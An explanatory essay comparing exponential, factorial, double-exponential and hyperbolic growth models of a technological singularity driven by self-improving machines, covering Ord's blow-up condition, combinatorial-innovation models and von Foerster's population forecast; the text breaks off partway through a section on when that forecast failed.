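# The singularity as a growth curve: exponential, factorial and super-exponential models of self-improving machines

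## What is claimed, and what "singularity" and "slope" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which machines design better machines and technology changes faster than people can follow. Writers often draw it as a rising curve, with some measure of technological capability plotted against time. They argue that once machines can improve machines, each improvement makes the next one larger or quicker to arrive, so the curve gets steeper. At the singularity, the curve is vertical, or so close to vertical that nobody living through it could tell the difference.

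Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). Once a machine is good enough, he wrote, people can set it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the arrival of superhuman intelligence in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it in 2005.

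### The loop behind the curve

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes its input. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, sound from the speaker enters the microphone, comes out louder and enters the microphone again. In AI, the output is a more capable system and the input is research work, which that system can do better than the previous one.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this recursive self-improvement. In Ord's usage, the term covers everything from humans still doing almost all of the research to AI doing all of it. It applies whether a system edits its own files or builds a separate successor, and even if the gains soon fizzle out. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because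 training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

Recursive self-improvement, defined this broadly, has already begun in a small way. Ord's examples include AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and systems that help write their successors' code. Some feedback loops die away, as an echo in a room does, so we can infer little about the growth curve from the existence of this one.

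### Meanings of "singularity"

For Kurzweil the word stands for accelerating change. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth" and expects it before the middle of this century. He is explicit that growth rates stay finite throughout and that the curve has no mathematical break in it. (Slightly confusingly, he illustrates the history of the word with the function 1/x, which does run off to infinity as x approaches zero.)

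Vinge's sense of "singularity" concerns prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the decisive event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded". Vinge also expected such minds to build still smarter ones at ever shorter intervals, which is a claim about speed. But his main point is a reason not to draw any curve past the event.

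In Good's sense, the singularity is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability through the loop just described. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this as the core meaning, whether or not the rise continues to infinity. He distinguishes it from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster without thinking better, and says either could happen without the other. A growth curve could therefore plot speed or intelligence, and the two curves need not have the same shape.

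In the strict mathematical sense, a quantity has a singularity at a date if it exceeds every finite level before that date.

People tend to mix these ideas, and the result is not always coherent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), argued that the ideas he associated with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good support one another in their modest versions and contradict one another in their strong ones. For example, extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to the year 2099 conflicts with Vinge's idea that nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear. It also conflicts with Good's idea that progress will outrun the extended line once those minds do the engineering.

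In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. The right-hand column of the table below adds what each meaning implies about a growth curve.

| Meaning | What happens | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Bends upward |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | Depends on the strength of the effect |
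| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter in a strong loop | Rises sharply, perhaps to infinity |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A mind smarter than any human appears | Any rising line will do |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee what comes next | None implied |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over | None implied |
| Complexity disaster | Interconnection pays more and more, but instability grows until a crisis | Rises steeply, then changes character |
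| Inflexion point | Growth along an S-shaped curve passes its fastest moment | Steepest at the singularity, flatter afterwards |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress goes to infinity in finite time | Vertical at a finite date |

The inflexion point differs from the other definitions because it places the singularity at the moment when the curve stops getting steeper. The emergence of superintelligence could seem sudden even if progress were steady. Sandberg sketches a model in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year, starting far below the human level. Few people notice the early progress. When machines then pass through the narrow range of human ability, observers see what looks like a sudden leap although the rate of progress has not changed, so their shock is poor evidence that the curve is getting steeper.

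The curve model takes its causal mechanism from the idea of self-improving technology (or the intelligence explosion, a more specific form of that idea) and its shape from the idea of accelerating change. Some of its equations reach infinity at a finite date, but the model does not depend on a forecast of infinite progress. Sandberg reports that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects it. The equations may describe a stretch of years well and fail as that date approaches. Sandberg compares them to theories of gravity, whose singularities physicists read as marking where the theory stops applying. He regrets that the word "singularity" has led some critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

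### Slope, growth rate and doubling time

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Its slope is the amount it gains per year, which is 1 in the first year, then 2, 4, 8 and 16. Its growth rate is that gain divided by the level at the start of the year, and this comes to 100 per cent every time. Its doubling time is one year throughout. (Measured from moment to moment, the growth rate of this curve is about 69 per cent a year, because the gains themselves grow within the year. Either way it is constant.)

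Growth rate and doubling time are two ways of expressing the same speed. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives some conversions in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre. A bank account that grows by 1 per cent a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3 per cent doubles in about 23. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows by about 60 per cent a year.

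Two other series show the difference between slope and growth rate. The first is the square numbers. The second is the factorials, where the multiplier goes up by one at each step, so the quantity doubles, then triples, then quadruples.

| Series | Values | Slope | Growth rate (per cent) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 300, 125, 78, 56, 44 | Lengthens from 6 to 23 months |
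| Doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 100 every year | 12 months |
| Factorials | 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720 | 1, 4, 18, 96, 600 | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 | Shortens from 12 to about 5 months |

The slope rises in all three rows, so observing that progress keeps getting steeper does not distinguish between them. The squares get steeper even though their growth rate falls towards zero and their doubling time keeps lengthening. Even the bank account at 1 per cent would eventually overtake them. A plain exponential also gets steeper, though its proportional gain is the same every year. If self-improving machines change the law by which technology grows, the growth rate has to rise, as it does in the bottom row.

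Kurzweil's chapter contains both the weak claim and the strong one. He writes that the pace of technical progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. A slope that doubles every ten years belongs to an ordinary exponential with a growth rate of about 7 per cent a year, and its gains over a century already add up to some 15,000 years' worth. So his figure requires little more than a constant growth rate. Elsewhere in the chapter he makes the much stronger claim that the growth rate of information technology is itself growing exponentially, because cheaper technology attracts more investment.

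His "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend supposedly becomes noticeable and then explosive, has a related problem, because its position depends on the scale of the graph. An exponential has no point at which it turns vertical. On a ten-year graph of the doubling series, the line seems to take off around year seven, but on a twenty-year graph, year seven lies flat along the axis and the line seems to take off at about year seventeen.

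A rising growth rate does not guarantee growth faster than every exponential. An economy whose growth rate rose from 2 per cent towards 3, without ever passing 3, would eventually fall behind one that grew at a steady 4 per cent. Ord therefore counts growth as super-exponential only if its rate eventually passes every fixed level. Even super-exponential growth may not produce a singularity in the mathematical sense, since some super-exponential curves stay finite at every date.

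Felten's scepticism applies to these stronger conditions. He points out that a literal singularity requires the doubling time to shrink to zero, and he knows of no theoretical reason to expect one. He adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed that last point in a comment under the post, noting that human population once grew by about 0.001 per cent a year, later by 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise for ever, but asked whether there is room for economic growth of 10 per cent a year, or 100, which he thought most people would count as a singularity. This seems the better question to ask about the curve model, because Felten's case against a literal infinity does not rule out such rates.

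### Reading a logarithmic plot

All three series bend upward on an ordinary chart, which makes them hard to tell apart by eye. A logarithmic plot makes the differences visible because its vertical axis gives equal distances to equal ratios. The step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 16 to 32, so height measures the number of doublings.

The doubling series then climbs one unit a year in a straight line, through 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The squares climb quickly at first and then flatten, through 0, 2, 3.2, 4, 4.6 and 5.2. The factorials bend upward, through 0, 1, 2.6, 4.6, 6.9 and 9.5. The steepness of the line at any point is the growth rate there, so a plain exponential is straight, a falling growth rate bends the line down, and a rising one bends it up. Anyone who claims that the growth law has changed has to show an upward bend on a logarithmic plot. The bend should also persist, because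 a line that bends for a while and then straightens at a steeper slope would mean that one exponential had given way to a faster one.

The rule holds only when the time axis is linear. Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", is logarithmic on both axes. It plots the gap between successive milestones of evolution and technology against the number of years before the present. The gaps range from the two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points fall near a straight line, but on these axes that does not indicate exponential growth. The line's roughly one-to-one slope means that each gap is a fixed share of the time left before the chart's zero date, which is the present. Milestones that follow this pattern accumulate without limit as that date approaches, as in a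 mathematical singularity, which Kurzweil says he does not expect. Shifting the zero date by a few decades would move only the last few points, so nobody can read the date of a singularity off the chart.

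## Exponential, factorial and other super-exponential curves compared

An upward bend on a logarithmic plot means the growth rate is rising, but several growth laws produce this bend. The simplest way to tell them apart is to look at the multiplier, the ratio of each value to the one before it.

In the doubling series, 2^n, each term is the previous one times a multiplier that is always 2. For factorials, the multiplier goes up by one each time. For example, 10! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and 11! is 11 times that. In double exponential growth, such as 2^(2^n), the multiplier squares at every step. Starting from n = 0, the first five values are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and the multipliers between them are 2, 4, 16 and 256.

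Unlike an exponential or factorial curve, a hyperbola goes to infinity at a finite step. For example, 10/(10 − n) starts at 1 and has its singularity at step 10. Its first multipliers are 10/9, 9/8 and 8/7, and even the ninth is only 2. The tenth would require dividing by zero, so the curve has no value at step 10. After that, the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless as levels of technology.

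| Law | Formula | Multiplier per step | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^n | Always 2 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Factorial | n! | Goes up by one | 6 | 120 | 3,628,800 |
| Double exponential | 2^(2^n) | Squares | 256 | About 4.3 billion | About 10^308 |
| Hyperbola | 10/(10 − n) | Creeps up to 2, then runs out | 1.4 | 2 | None |

Early values are a poor guide to which law a process follows, because a law that is faster in the long run can trail at first. The factorial trails the exponential 2^n until n = 4, when it reaches 24 against 16. It trails the steeper exponential 10^n until n = 25, although both grow tenfold at the tenth step. The hyperbola has the lowest value in the table at both n = 3 and n = 5. If each step is a year and the curves are smooth between steps, the hyperbola overtakes 2^n about three and a half days before the end of year ten, and it overtakes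 the factorial about 87 seconds before the end.

### The same laws as equations

The steps in the table could be years or generations of machines. To compare the laws without choosing a step, we can describe each one by how its slope depends on its level:

dA/dt = f(A)

In the equation dA/dt = f(A), A is the quantity that grows, such as the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is its slope, and f is a rule that gives the slope at each level of A. The equation describes a feedback loop because the current level of A determines how fast A grows. It leaves out anything that depends only on time, such as a research budget that rises every year regardless of results. The growth rate is f(A)/A.

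An exponential's slope is proportional to its level, so f(A) = kA, where k is a constant. The hyperbola 1/(t* − t), where t* is the date of the singularity, has a slope of 1/(t* − t)^2, which is the square of its level, so f(A) = A^2.

If A grows as a double exponential, its natural logarithm, ln A, grows as an ordinary exponential, so the slope of ln A is proportional to ln A. That slope is also the growth rate of A, so f(A) = kA ln A.

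The factorial takes a little more work. A standard approximation, due to the mathematician James Stirling, puts ln(t!) at about t ln t − t when t is large. The slope of this expression is ln t, so after t steps a factorial has a growth rate of about ln t. (The factorials' growth rates of 100, 200 and 300 per cent, given earlier, were gains over a whole step. The rate here runs from moment to moment, as f(A)/A always does.)

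To find f, we need this rate in terms of the level A instead of the time t. Since ln A is roughly t ln t, ln ln A is roughly ln t + ln ln t. For large t the second term is small compared with the first, so ln t is approximately ln ln A. For factorial growth, f(A) is therefore about A ln ln A. This approximation overestimates the growth rate by 15 to 30 per cent between the tenth step and the thousandth, and the error shrinks only slowly after that, but it is accurate enough to place factorial growth between exponential and double exponential growth.

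### A test for a finite-time singularity

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a test for singularities that requires only f. If the slope at level A is f(A), each further unit of A takes 1/f(A) units of time. Adding up these times over all levels, from the starting point to infinity, gives the duration of the whole climb:

t* = the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity

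If the integral is finite, the curve has a singularity at that date; otherwise the curve has a finite value at every date, however fast it grows. The rule f must also stay positive from the starting level upward, because growth stops at the first level where it does not. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Mathematicians call it Osgood's criterion, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies it to self-improving AI systems.

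The integral is easier to picture as a sum of doubling times. If k = 1 and f(A) = A, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. If instead f(A) = A^2 and A starts at 1, the first doubling takes half a unit, the next a quarter and the next an eighth. These times add up to 1, so the singularity occurs one unit after the start.

The case f(A) = A ln A falls between these two. Starting from 2, successive doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. These times shrink towards zero, but only about as fast as the terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose sum grows without limit. The resulting curve, a double exponential, therefore never reaches infinity in finite time. Felten's requirement for a literal singularity, that the doubling time shrink to zero, is necessary but not sufficient.

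With f(A) = A^1.001, each doubling takes only about 0.07 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times still have a finite sum, because they shrink by a constant ratio. From a starting level of 1, the sum is 1,000 units. Jafari and colleagues give a general upper limit on the time to singularity for any power p above 1. If the slope is always at least aA^p, the singularity arrives no later than A0^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)), where A0 is the starting level. With a and A0 both equal to 1, that limit is 1 for p = 2, 10 for p = 1.1 and 1,000 for p = 1.001. For p of 1 or less there is no singularity, provided a stays bounded.

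The factorial fails the test too. Once A is large, ln ln A is smaller than ln A, so a factorial takes longer than a double exponential to climb through each level. Since the double exponential already takes for ever, the factorial does as well. (The series itself makes the same point: n! is a finite number for every n.)

| f(A) | Curve | Growth rate at A = 1 million | Growth rate at A = 1 trillion | Singularity |
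|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exponential | 1 | 1 | No |
| A ln ln A | Roughly factorial | 2.6 | 3.3 | No |
| A ln A | Double exponential | 13.8 | 27.6 | No |
| A^1.001 | Like 1/(t* − t)^1000 | 1.01 | 1.03 | Yes |
| A^2 | Hyperbola, 1/(t* − t) | 1 million | 1 trillion | Yes |

Factorial growth is one kind of super-exponential growth because its growth rate, ln t at step t, eventually passes every fixed level. The rate rises slowly, however, and takes about 22,000 steps to reach 10.

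The table also shows that whether a curve has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it grows. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year. The curve with f(A) = A^1.001 then takes some 720 years to reach 10^301 and about 1,440 to reach its singularity. The double exponential, which has no singularity, passes 10^308 in ten years. Over any period that matters to people alive now, the A^1.001 curve is practically an exponential, and the double exponential grows much faster.

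### What the usual power law hides

Most recent models of recursive self-improvement use the power law dA/dt = kA^p for f. It is convenient because varying a single number, the feedback exponent p (r in Ord's notation), produces many kinds of growth, though not all. Growth is linear at p = 0, quadratic at p = 1/2, exponential at p = 1, and hyperbolic when p is above 1.

At p = 0.999 the solution grows like t^1000, which is slower than an exponential. At p = 1.001 it grows like 1/(t* − t)^1000, which has a singularity at t = t*. The solution is exponential only at p = 1, and no value of p yields a factorial or a double exponential. Every p above 1 produces a singularity, so a researcher who fits this equation and finds faster-than-exponential growth must forecast one.

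Ord shows that a family of growth laws fits into the gap. After A ln A comes A ln A ln ln A, which gives a triple exponential, and each further logarithm adds another level of exponentiation. None of these laws produces a singularity, but raising the last factor in any of them to a power even slightly above 1 makes the integral finite and so produces one. Ord's table of growth laws goes straight from A to A ln A, but the factorial falls between them, at about A ln ln A.

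The power law also leaves out some growth that ends in a singularity, because not all such growth is hyperbolic. If f(A) = A(ln A)^2, the curve rises above every hyperbola as the singularity approaches, but less of its growth comes in the final moment. If f(A) = e^A, the curve stays below every hyperbola as the singularity approaches, and both become infinite at the same time.

Ord illustrates the confusion with a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continues, he points out, the quantity grows "merely" as e^(0.05t^2), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Someone used to the power law would see the growth rate rising and wrongly conclude that the curve was a hyperbola.

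That formula treats the percentages as instantaneous growth rates. If they are gains over whole months, the monthly multipliers are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and so on, rising by 0.1 each time. The curve is then a slower version of the factorial, whose multipliers rise by 1. Both readings give roughly a sixfold rise after six months, but after a year the formula gives a rise of about 1,340 times and the monthly multipliers about 310 times. Neither curve has a singularity, so Ord's point holds on both readings.

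A forecaster who fitted a power law to e^(0.05t^2) by matching its level, its growth rate and the speed at which the growth rate is rising would always predict a singularity t months ahead. After one year, the predicted date would be twelve months away, and after two years it would be twenty-four months away. For the double exponential whose first doubling takes one year, the same method always puts the singularity about seventeen months ahead. The forecaster would see growth accelerate as the model predicted, while the date kept moving back.

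Ord argues that the zone between exponential and singular growth looks so thin only if we assume a power law and then pick p at random. If we do not know the form of f, we have no reason to give A ln A a probability of zero. An economist could object that the zone is too narrow to matter, since economists already call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because it requires p to be exactly 1, and Ord's zone looks even narrower.

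Ord also suggests how A ln A could arise. Let A be the number of AI researchers working to improve AI, and suppose each one's contribution is proportional to ln A because researchers learn a little from one another's work. Their combined contribution is then proportional to A ln A. Kurzweil made the same argument over two decades earlier, and preferred this form because it avoids infinity. Ord concedes that the case is fragile, since growth could easily leave the zone if good ideas ran out or researchers duplicated one another's work. He would consider the zone a minor detail if continuous equations fully described the process, but it becomes much wider when each cycle of improvement takes a definite length of time.

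Jafari and colleagues propose that AI developers estimate the feedback exponent from their own records, by checking whether improvement speeds up more than in proportion to capability. Their theorem requires the slope to stay above aA^p, with the same p above 1, at every level up to infinity, but a measurement covers only a limited range. For f(A) = A ln A, the exponent at any level is 1 + 1/ln A, so a perfectly accurate measurement at A = 1 million would give 1.07. The exponent stays above 1 but falls towards it as A grows, and growth never reaches a singularity. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless we already have good reason to trust a particular form of f. An exponent above 1 is some evidence for singular growth, and whether the exponent is rising or falling is further evidence.

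### Inventions made from inventions

The usual reason suggested for factorial growth in technology is that inventions are combinations of earlier inventions. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Each invention can then become part of others, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of inventions.

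How fast the number of combinations grows depends on what counts as a combination. Ten ingredients make 45 pairs and 1,013 different sets of two or more. If the order matters, as it might in a manufacturing process, ten operations can be arranged in 3,628,800 (10!) sequences. The tenth operation can go into any of ten positions in each sequence of the other nine, so it multiplies the number of sequences by ten.

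A true factorial curve requires the order of the ingredients to matter and their stock to grow by exactly one at each step. The second condition is less plausible. If successful combinations join the stock, it grows at an increasing rate, and the curve rises much faster than a factorial.

The "theory of the adjacent possible", associated with the biologist Stuart Kauffman, describes this stronger feedback. The adjacent possible consists of everything that people could make next from what exists now. Its central equation, often called the TAP equation, counts the number of existing items, M, from one step to the next:

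next M = (1 − μ)M + α2 C(M, 2) + α3 C(M, 3) + ... up to sets of all M items

C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, αi is the share of those combinations that yield something new, and μ is the share of existing items that become obsolete. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) starts with the extreme case in which every combination yields something new and nothing becomes obsolete. Two items then become 3, 7, 127 and about 10^38 in successive steps. In the next step, that last number becomes the exponent.

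With lower success rates, the curve stays nearly flat for a long time and then explodes. If one combination in a hundred works, two items grow to more than 10 billion in 85 steps. If one in 10,000 works, this takes 7,800 steps. The curve eventually explodes because each extra item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, since it can replace an ingredient in anything people could already make. The wait for each new item is therefore at most half as long as the one before, and the sum of these waits is finite, as it was for the hyperbola. M remains finite at every step because each step adds only a finite number of items, but Cortês and colleagues regard this as a by-product of counting in steps and show that any continuous version of the equation reaches infinity in finite time.

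Making large combinations harder delays the explosion without preventing it. When each additional ingredient cuts the success rate by a factor of 10, a run that starts with two items takes 18 steps to explode. A factor of 100 makes it 144 steps, and a factor of 1,000 makes it 1,392. Obsolescence also delays the explosion, and prevents it only if it is strong enough to wipe out the whole stock. In one example, the critical rate is 0.5 per cent per step, and a rate of 0.4999 per cent only postpones the explosion from step 85 to step 686.

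In one variant, Cortês and colleagues add a second way to create new items, improving a single existing item, and make it far more productive than combination. The stock then grows exponentially at 1 per cent per step. After about 210 steps, when it has grown from 2 items to around 17, combinations take over and the curve shoots up. Until then, growth is so close to exponential that the curve gives essentially no warning of the change. If growth worked this way, a long straight line on a logarithmic plot would not be evidence that exponential growth will continue.

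Combining items in pairs is enough to produce super-exponential growth. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, study a continuous-time version in which new items appear at random. If items arise only from single predecessors, growth is exponential. If pairs can also combine, at any rate above zero, and nothing becomes obsolete, the number of items reaches infinity in a finite time with probability 1. With obsolescence, the number either reaches infinity or falls to zero.

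If only pairs can combine, n items give n(n − 1)/2 combinations. If each pair yields a new item at an average rate of one per unit of time, the expected wait for the next item is 2/(n(n − 1)). Starting from two items, the waits are 1, 1/3, 1/6, 1/10 and so on, which add up to 2. For large n the number of pairs is about half of n^2, so this is the hyperbola's rule, f(A) proportional to A^2. When sets of every size count equally, f grows like 2^A, which behaves like Ord's e^A and explains the long plateau before the explosion. Neither pairs alone nor sets of every size produce a factorial curve.

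### When combinatorial search yields only exponential progress

Both models count items, and assume that every successful combination adds to technology and that trying combinations costs nothing. Economists have questioned both assumptions. George Akerlof is said to have raised the quality of the combinations at a seminar on the subject, asking whether most of them would be like chicken ice cream.

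Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, accepts the combinatorial feedback but argues that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to process an abundance of potential ideas into usable form. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, illustrates his argument with a stock of 100 ideas. These form 4,950 pairs, and if 1 per cent are viable, researchers who test them all find 49 new ideas. The stock of 149 then offers 6,076 new pairs, which yield about 60 more ideas. Growth looks roughly exponential for five periods and explodes in the sixth.

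Now suppose that testing a pair costs 1 million dollars. The American economy produced about 21 trillion dollars in 2020, enough to test at most 21 million pairs that year. Testing the 1.6 million new pairs in the fifth period would take less than a tenth of that output, but testing the 153 million in the sixth would take more than all of it. From then on, progress depends on the resources available for research, not on the number of possible ideas. Those resources grow in proportion to the economy, so the result is ordinary exponential growth.

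This outcome assumes that a constant share of pairs is viable and that the cost of a test does not change. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if combining ideas gets harder, and a singularity is possible if it gets easier. The essay mentions that artificial intelligence could make it easier but recounts that Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, doubt that this can last. Just 266 ideas allow about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. AI could speed up the search for a while in fields too large for human minds but not for machines. Eventually, they argue, any field accumulates too many ideas for any computer to search all the combinations.

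The large numbers make that argument look stronger than it is. There are too many combinations to search exhaustively, but nobody needs to examine them all to find good ones, and a system with better judgement could ignore nearly all of them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom the essay quotes, thought that he worked in this way and that useless combinations never entered his mind. An acceleration depends on how far better judgement could take researchers, which the number of combinations does not settle.

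Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, derives exponential growth in another way, from the quality of ideas. In his model, every combination of ingredients is a recipe with a productivity drawn at random from some distribution. Researchers evaluate recipes, and the economy uses the best one found so far. Progress therefore depends on how the productivity of the best recipe rises with K, the number of recipes evaluated.

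After K draws, the chance that the next one sets a new record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution, just as any one of K days has a 1/K chance of being the hottest. In a thin-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare very quickly. The simplest example is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of a draw above x is e^(−θx), where θ is a constant that sets how fast the tail thins. This chance equals 1/K when x is (ln K)/θ, so the best of K draws is about that large. Every doubling of the number of recipes therefore improves the best one by the same amount. If the number of recipes doubles every year, productivity rises in a straight line, and its growth rate falls towards zero.

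Combining ingredients makes up for this. N ingredients give 2^N recipes, since each recipe either includes or omits each ingredient. The logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. If that number grows by 2 per cent a year, so does productivity. Productivity then grows only exponentially, even though the number of recipes grows as a double exponential. In the model, the number of ingredients grows at a steady rate only because the number of researchers does.

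Under Jones's formula, if the number of recipes that researchers had tried grew like n!, the best one would improve like ln(n!), or about n ln n, which is barely faster than a straight line. The number of recipes tried can therefore grow factorially while progress is slower than exponential.

All this depends on the thin tail. In a Pareto distribution, where extreme values are much more common, the best of K draws grows like a power of K, so a double exponential number of recipes would produce double exponential progress. No one can directly observe how rare the best ideas are among all possible ones, but Jones offers an indirect test. With a Pareto tail, each valuable new idea is a large improvement on average, and a constant flow of them is enough for steady growth. Improvements are smaller with a thin tail, so steady growth requires an ever-increasing flow. The annual numbers of patents,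 breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which fits the thin tail. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the number of patents also depends on patent law and on how much firms gain by filing them.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that Weitzman's and Jones's explanations are hard to combine. With draws from a normal distribution, which is also thin-tailed, researchers who have reached a productivity of 1 must try about six combinations to find a better one, while those who have reached 5 must try more than 3 million. If each trial cost real resources, as in Weitzman's model, the economy could not afford enough trials and progress would slow. Jones's steady growth requires researchers to sort through most combinations at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. If ideas are thin-tailed and search is expensive, growth should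 therefore be slower than exponential, unless search costs fall fast enough to compensate.

### The lack of factorial curves in data

Published fits of a literal factorial to technological data are hard to find. One reason is that a mature factorial looks almost exactly like an exponential. Its growth rate rises by only about 2 per cent between step 100 and step 110, and ordinary noise would hide a change that small. Fitting a factorial also requires a date for the first step and a length for every later step, and the history of technology doesn't provide either.

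When researchers do compare combinatorial models with data, they are usually trying to explain another curve. *A simple combinatorial model of world economic history*, by Roger Koppl, Kauffman and two colleagues, applies the adjacent-possible equation to income per person, the variety of manufactured goods and the family tree of American patents. They argue that random tinkering was bound to produce an industrial revolution somewhere at some time. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) uses a related model to reproduce the main features of world population, economic growth and patent data, and describes innovation trends as often hyperbolic. Such a match shows only that combining inventions could have produced the curve, because many other feedback loops also give a long, slow rise followed by a sharp one.

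Counting combinations would give more direct evidence. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, whose work Jones cites, found that novel combinations of existing technologies accounted for about half of American patents in the nineteenth century and more than three-quarters in recent decades. But Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, judges the evidence thin overall and complains that economists have largely treated combinatorial growth as a metaphor instead of measuring it.

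Teng studied patented anti-allergic drugs, whose ingredients are unusually easy to identify because chemists can break the molecules down into functional groups, the standard units that govern how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent were new combinations of groups already in use, and only 13 per cent introduced a new group. The share of combinations rose over time as new groups became rarer. In Teng's model of the industry, removing recombination cuts growth by 80 per cent in the short run and stops it in the long run. With recombination, growth is sustained but does not explode. The evidence covers only one class of drugs, and the growth rates come from a model fitted to it. But in this case, where people mostly invent by combining, the estimated growth is closer to Jones's steady exponential than to a factorial or a hyperbola.

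## Super-exponential curves fitted to past technology and population

Researchers have fitted many hyperbolas and double exponentials, but rarely literal factorials, to long records of population, output and technology. The best-known of these curves reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, so we can check the forecast.

### A hyperbola for world population

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published the date in *Science* in November 1960. In the usual account, competition slows a population's growth as its numbers rise and eventually stops it, as happens to fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's team proposed that people reverse this effect by communicating and cooperating, so that a larger population forms a stronger "coalition" against nature and grows faster.

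They made the growth rate proportional to a power of the population, N^(1/k). The slope is then

dN/dt = a0 N^(1 + 1/k)

where a0 and k are constants. This is the power law dA/dt = kA^p under other names, with a feedback exponent p of 1 + 1/k, so any positive k gives a singularity. Von Foerster's team fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, and obtained

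N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. The typical error was about 7 per cent. With k at 0.99, p is about 2.01, so the curve is almost exactly the plain hyperbola. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains before the singularity.

The decimal .87 falls in mid-November. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. He adds that the published margin of error was five and a half years either way. That margin assumes the fitted formula is right. *End of the world in 2026?*, which offers an interactive version of the model, reports that a curve with k at 1.17 and a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

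Von Foerster's team defended the date by asking how closely earlier rulers could have predicted it from the population figures of their own times. They calculated that Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. A real hyperbola should give roughly the same date whenever the forecast is made. If the true curve had been a double exponential, successive forecasts would have given later and later dates.

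Demographers criticized the forecast. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that letters to *Science* called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Two years later, Harold Dorn wrote in the same journal that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events showed it to be unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). It took longer to fail than he predicted. The table compares the formula's mid-year values with rounded United Nations figures.

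| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | About 475 | 8.3 |

The last figure for actual population is a United Nations projection for 1 July, cited in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The formula gives a population of about 60 trillion one day before the singularity.

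### When and why the fit broke

Accounts differ on when the formula failed. Sandberg puts it at about 1970, SciTechDaily at about 1993 and *End of the world in 2026?* at around 2000. Much of the disagreement disappears if we look at the growth rate separately from the level.

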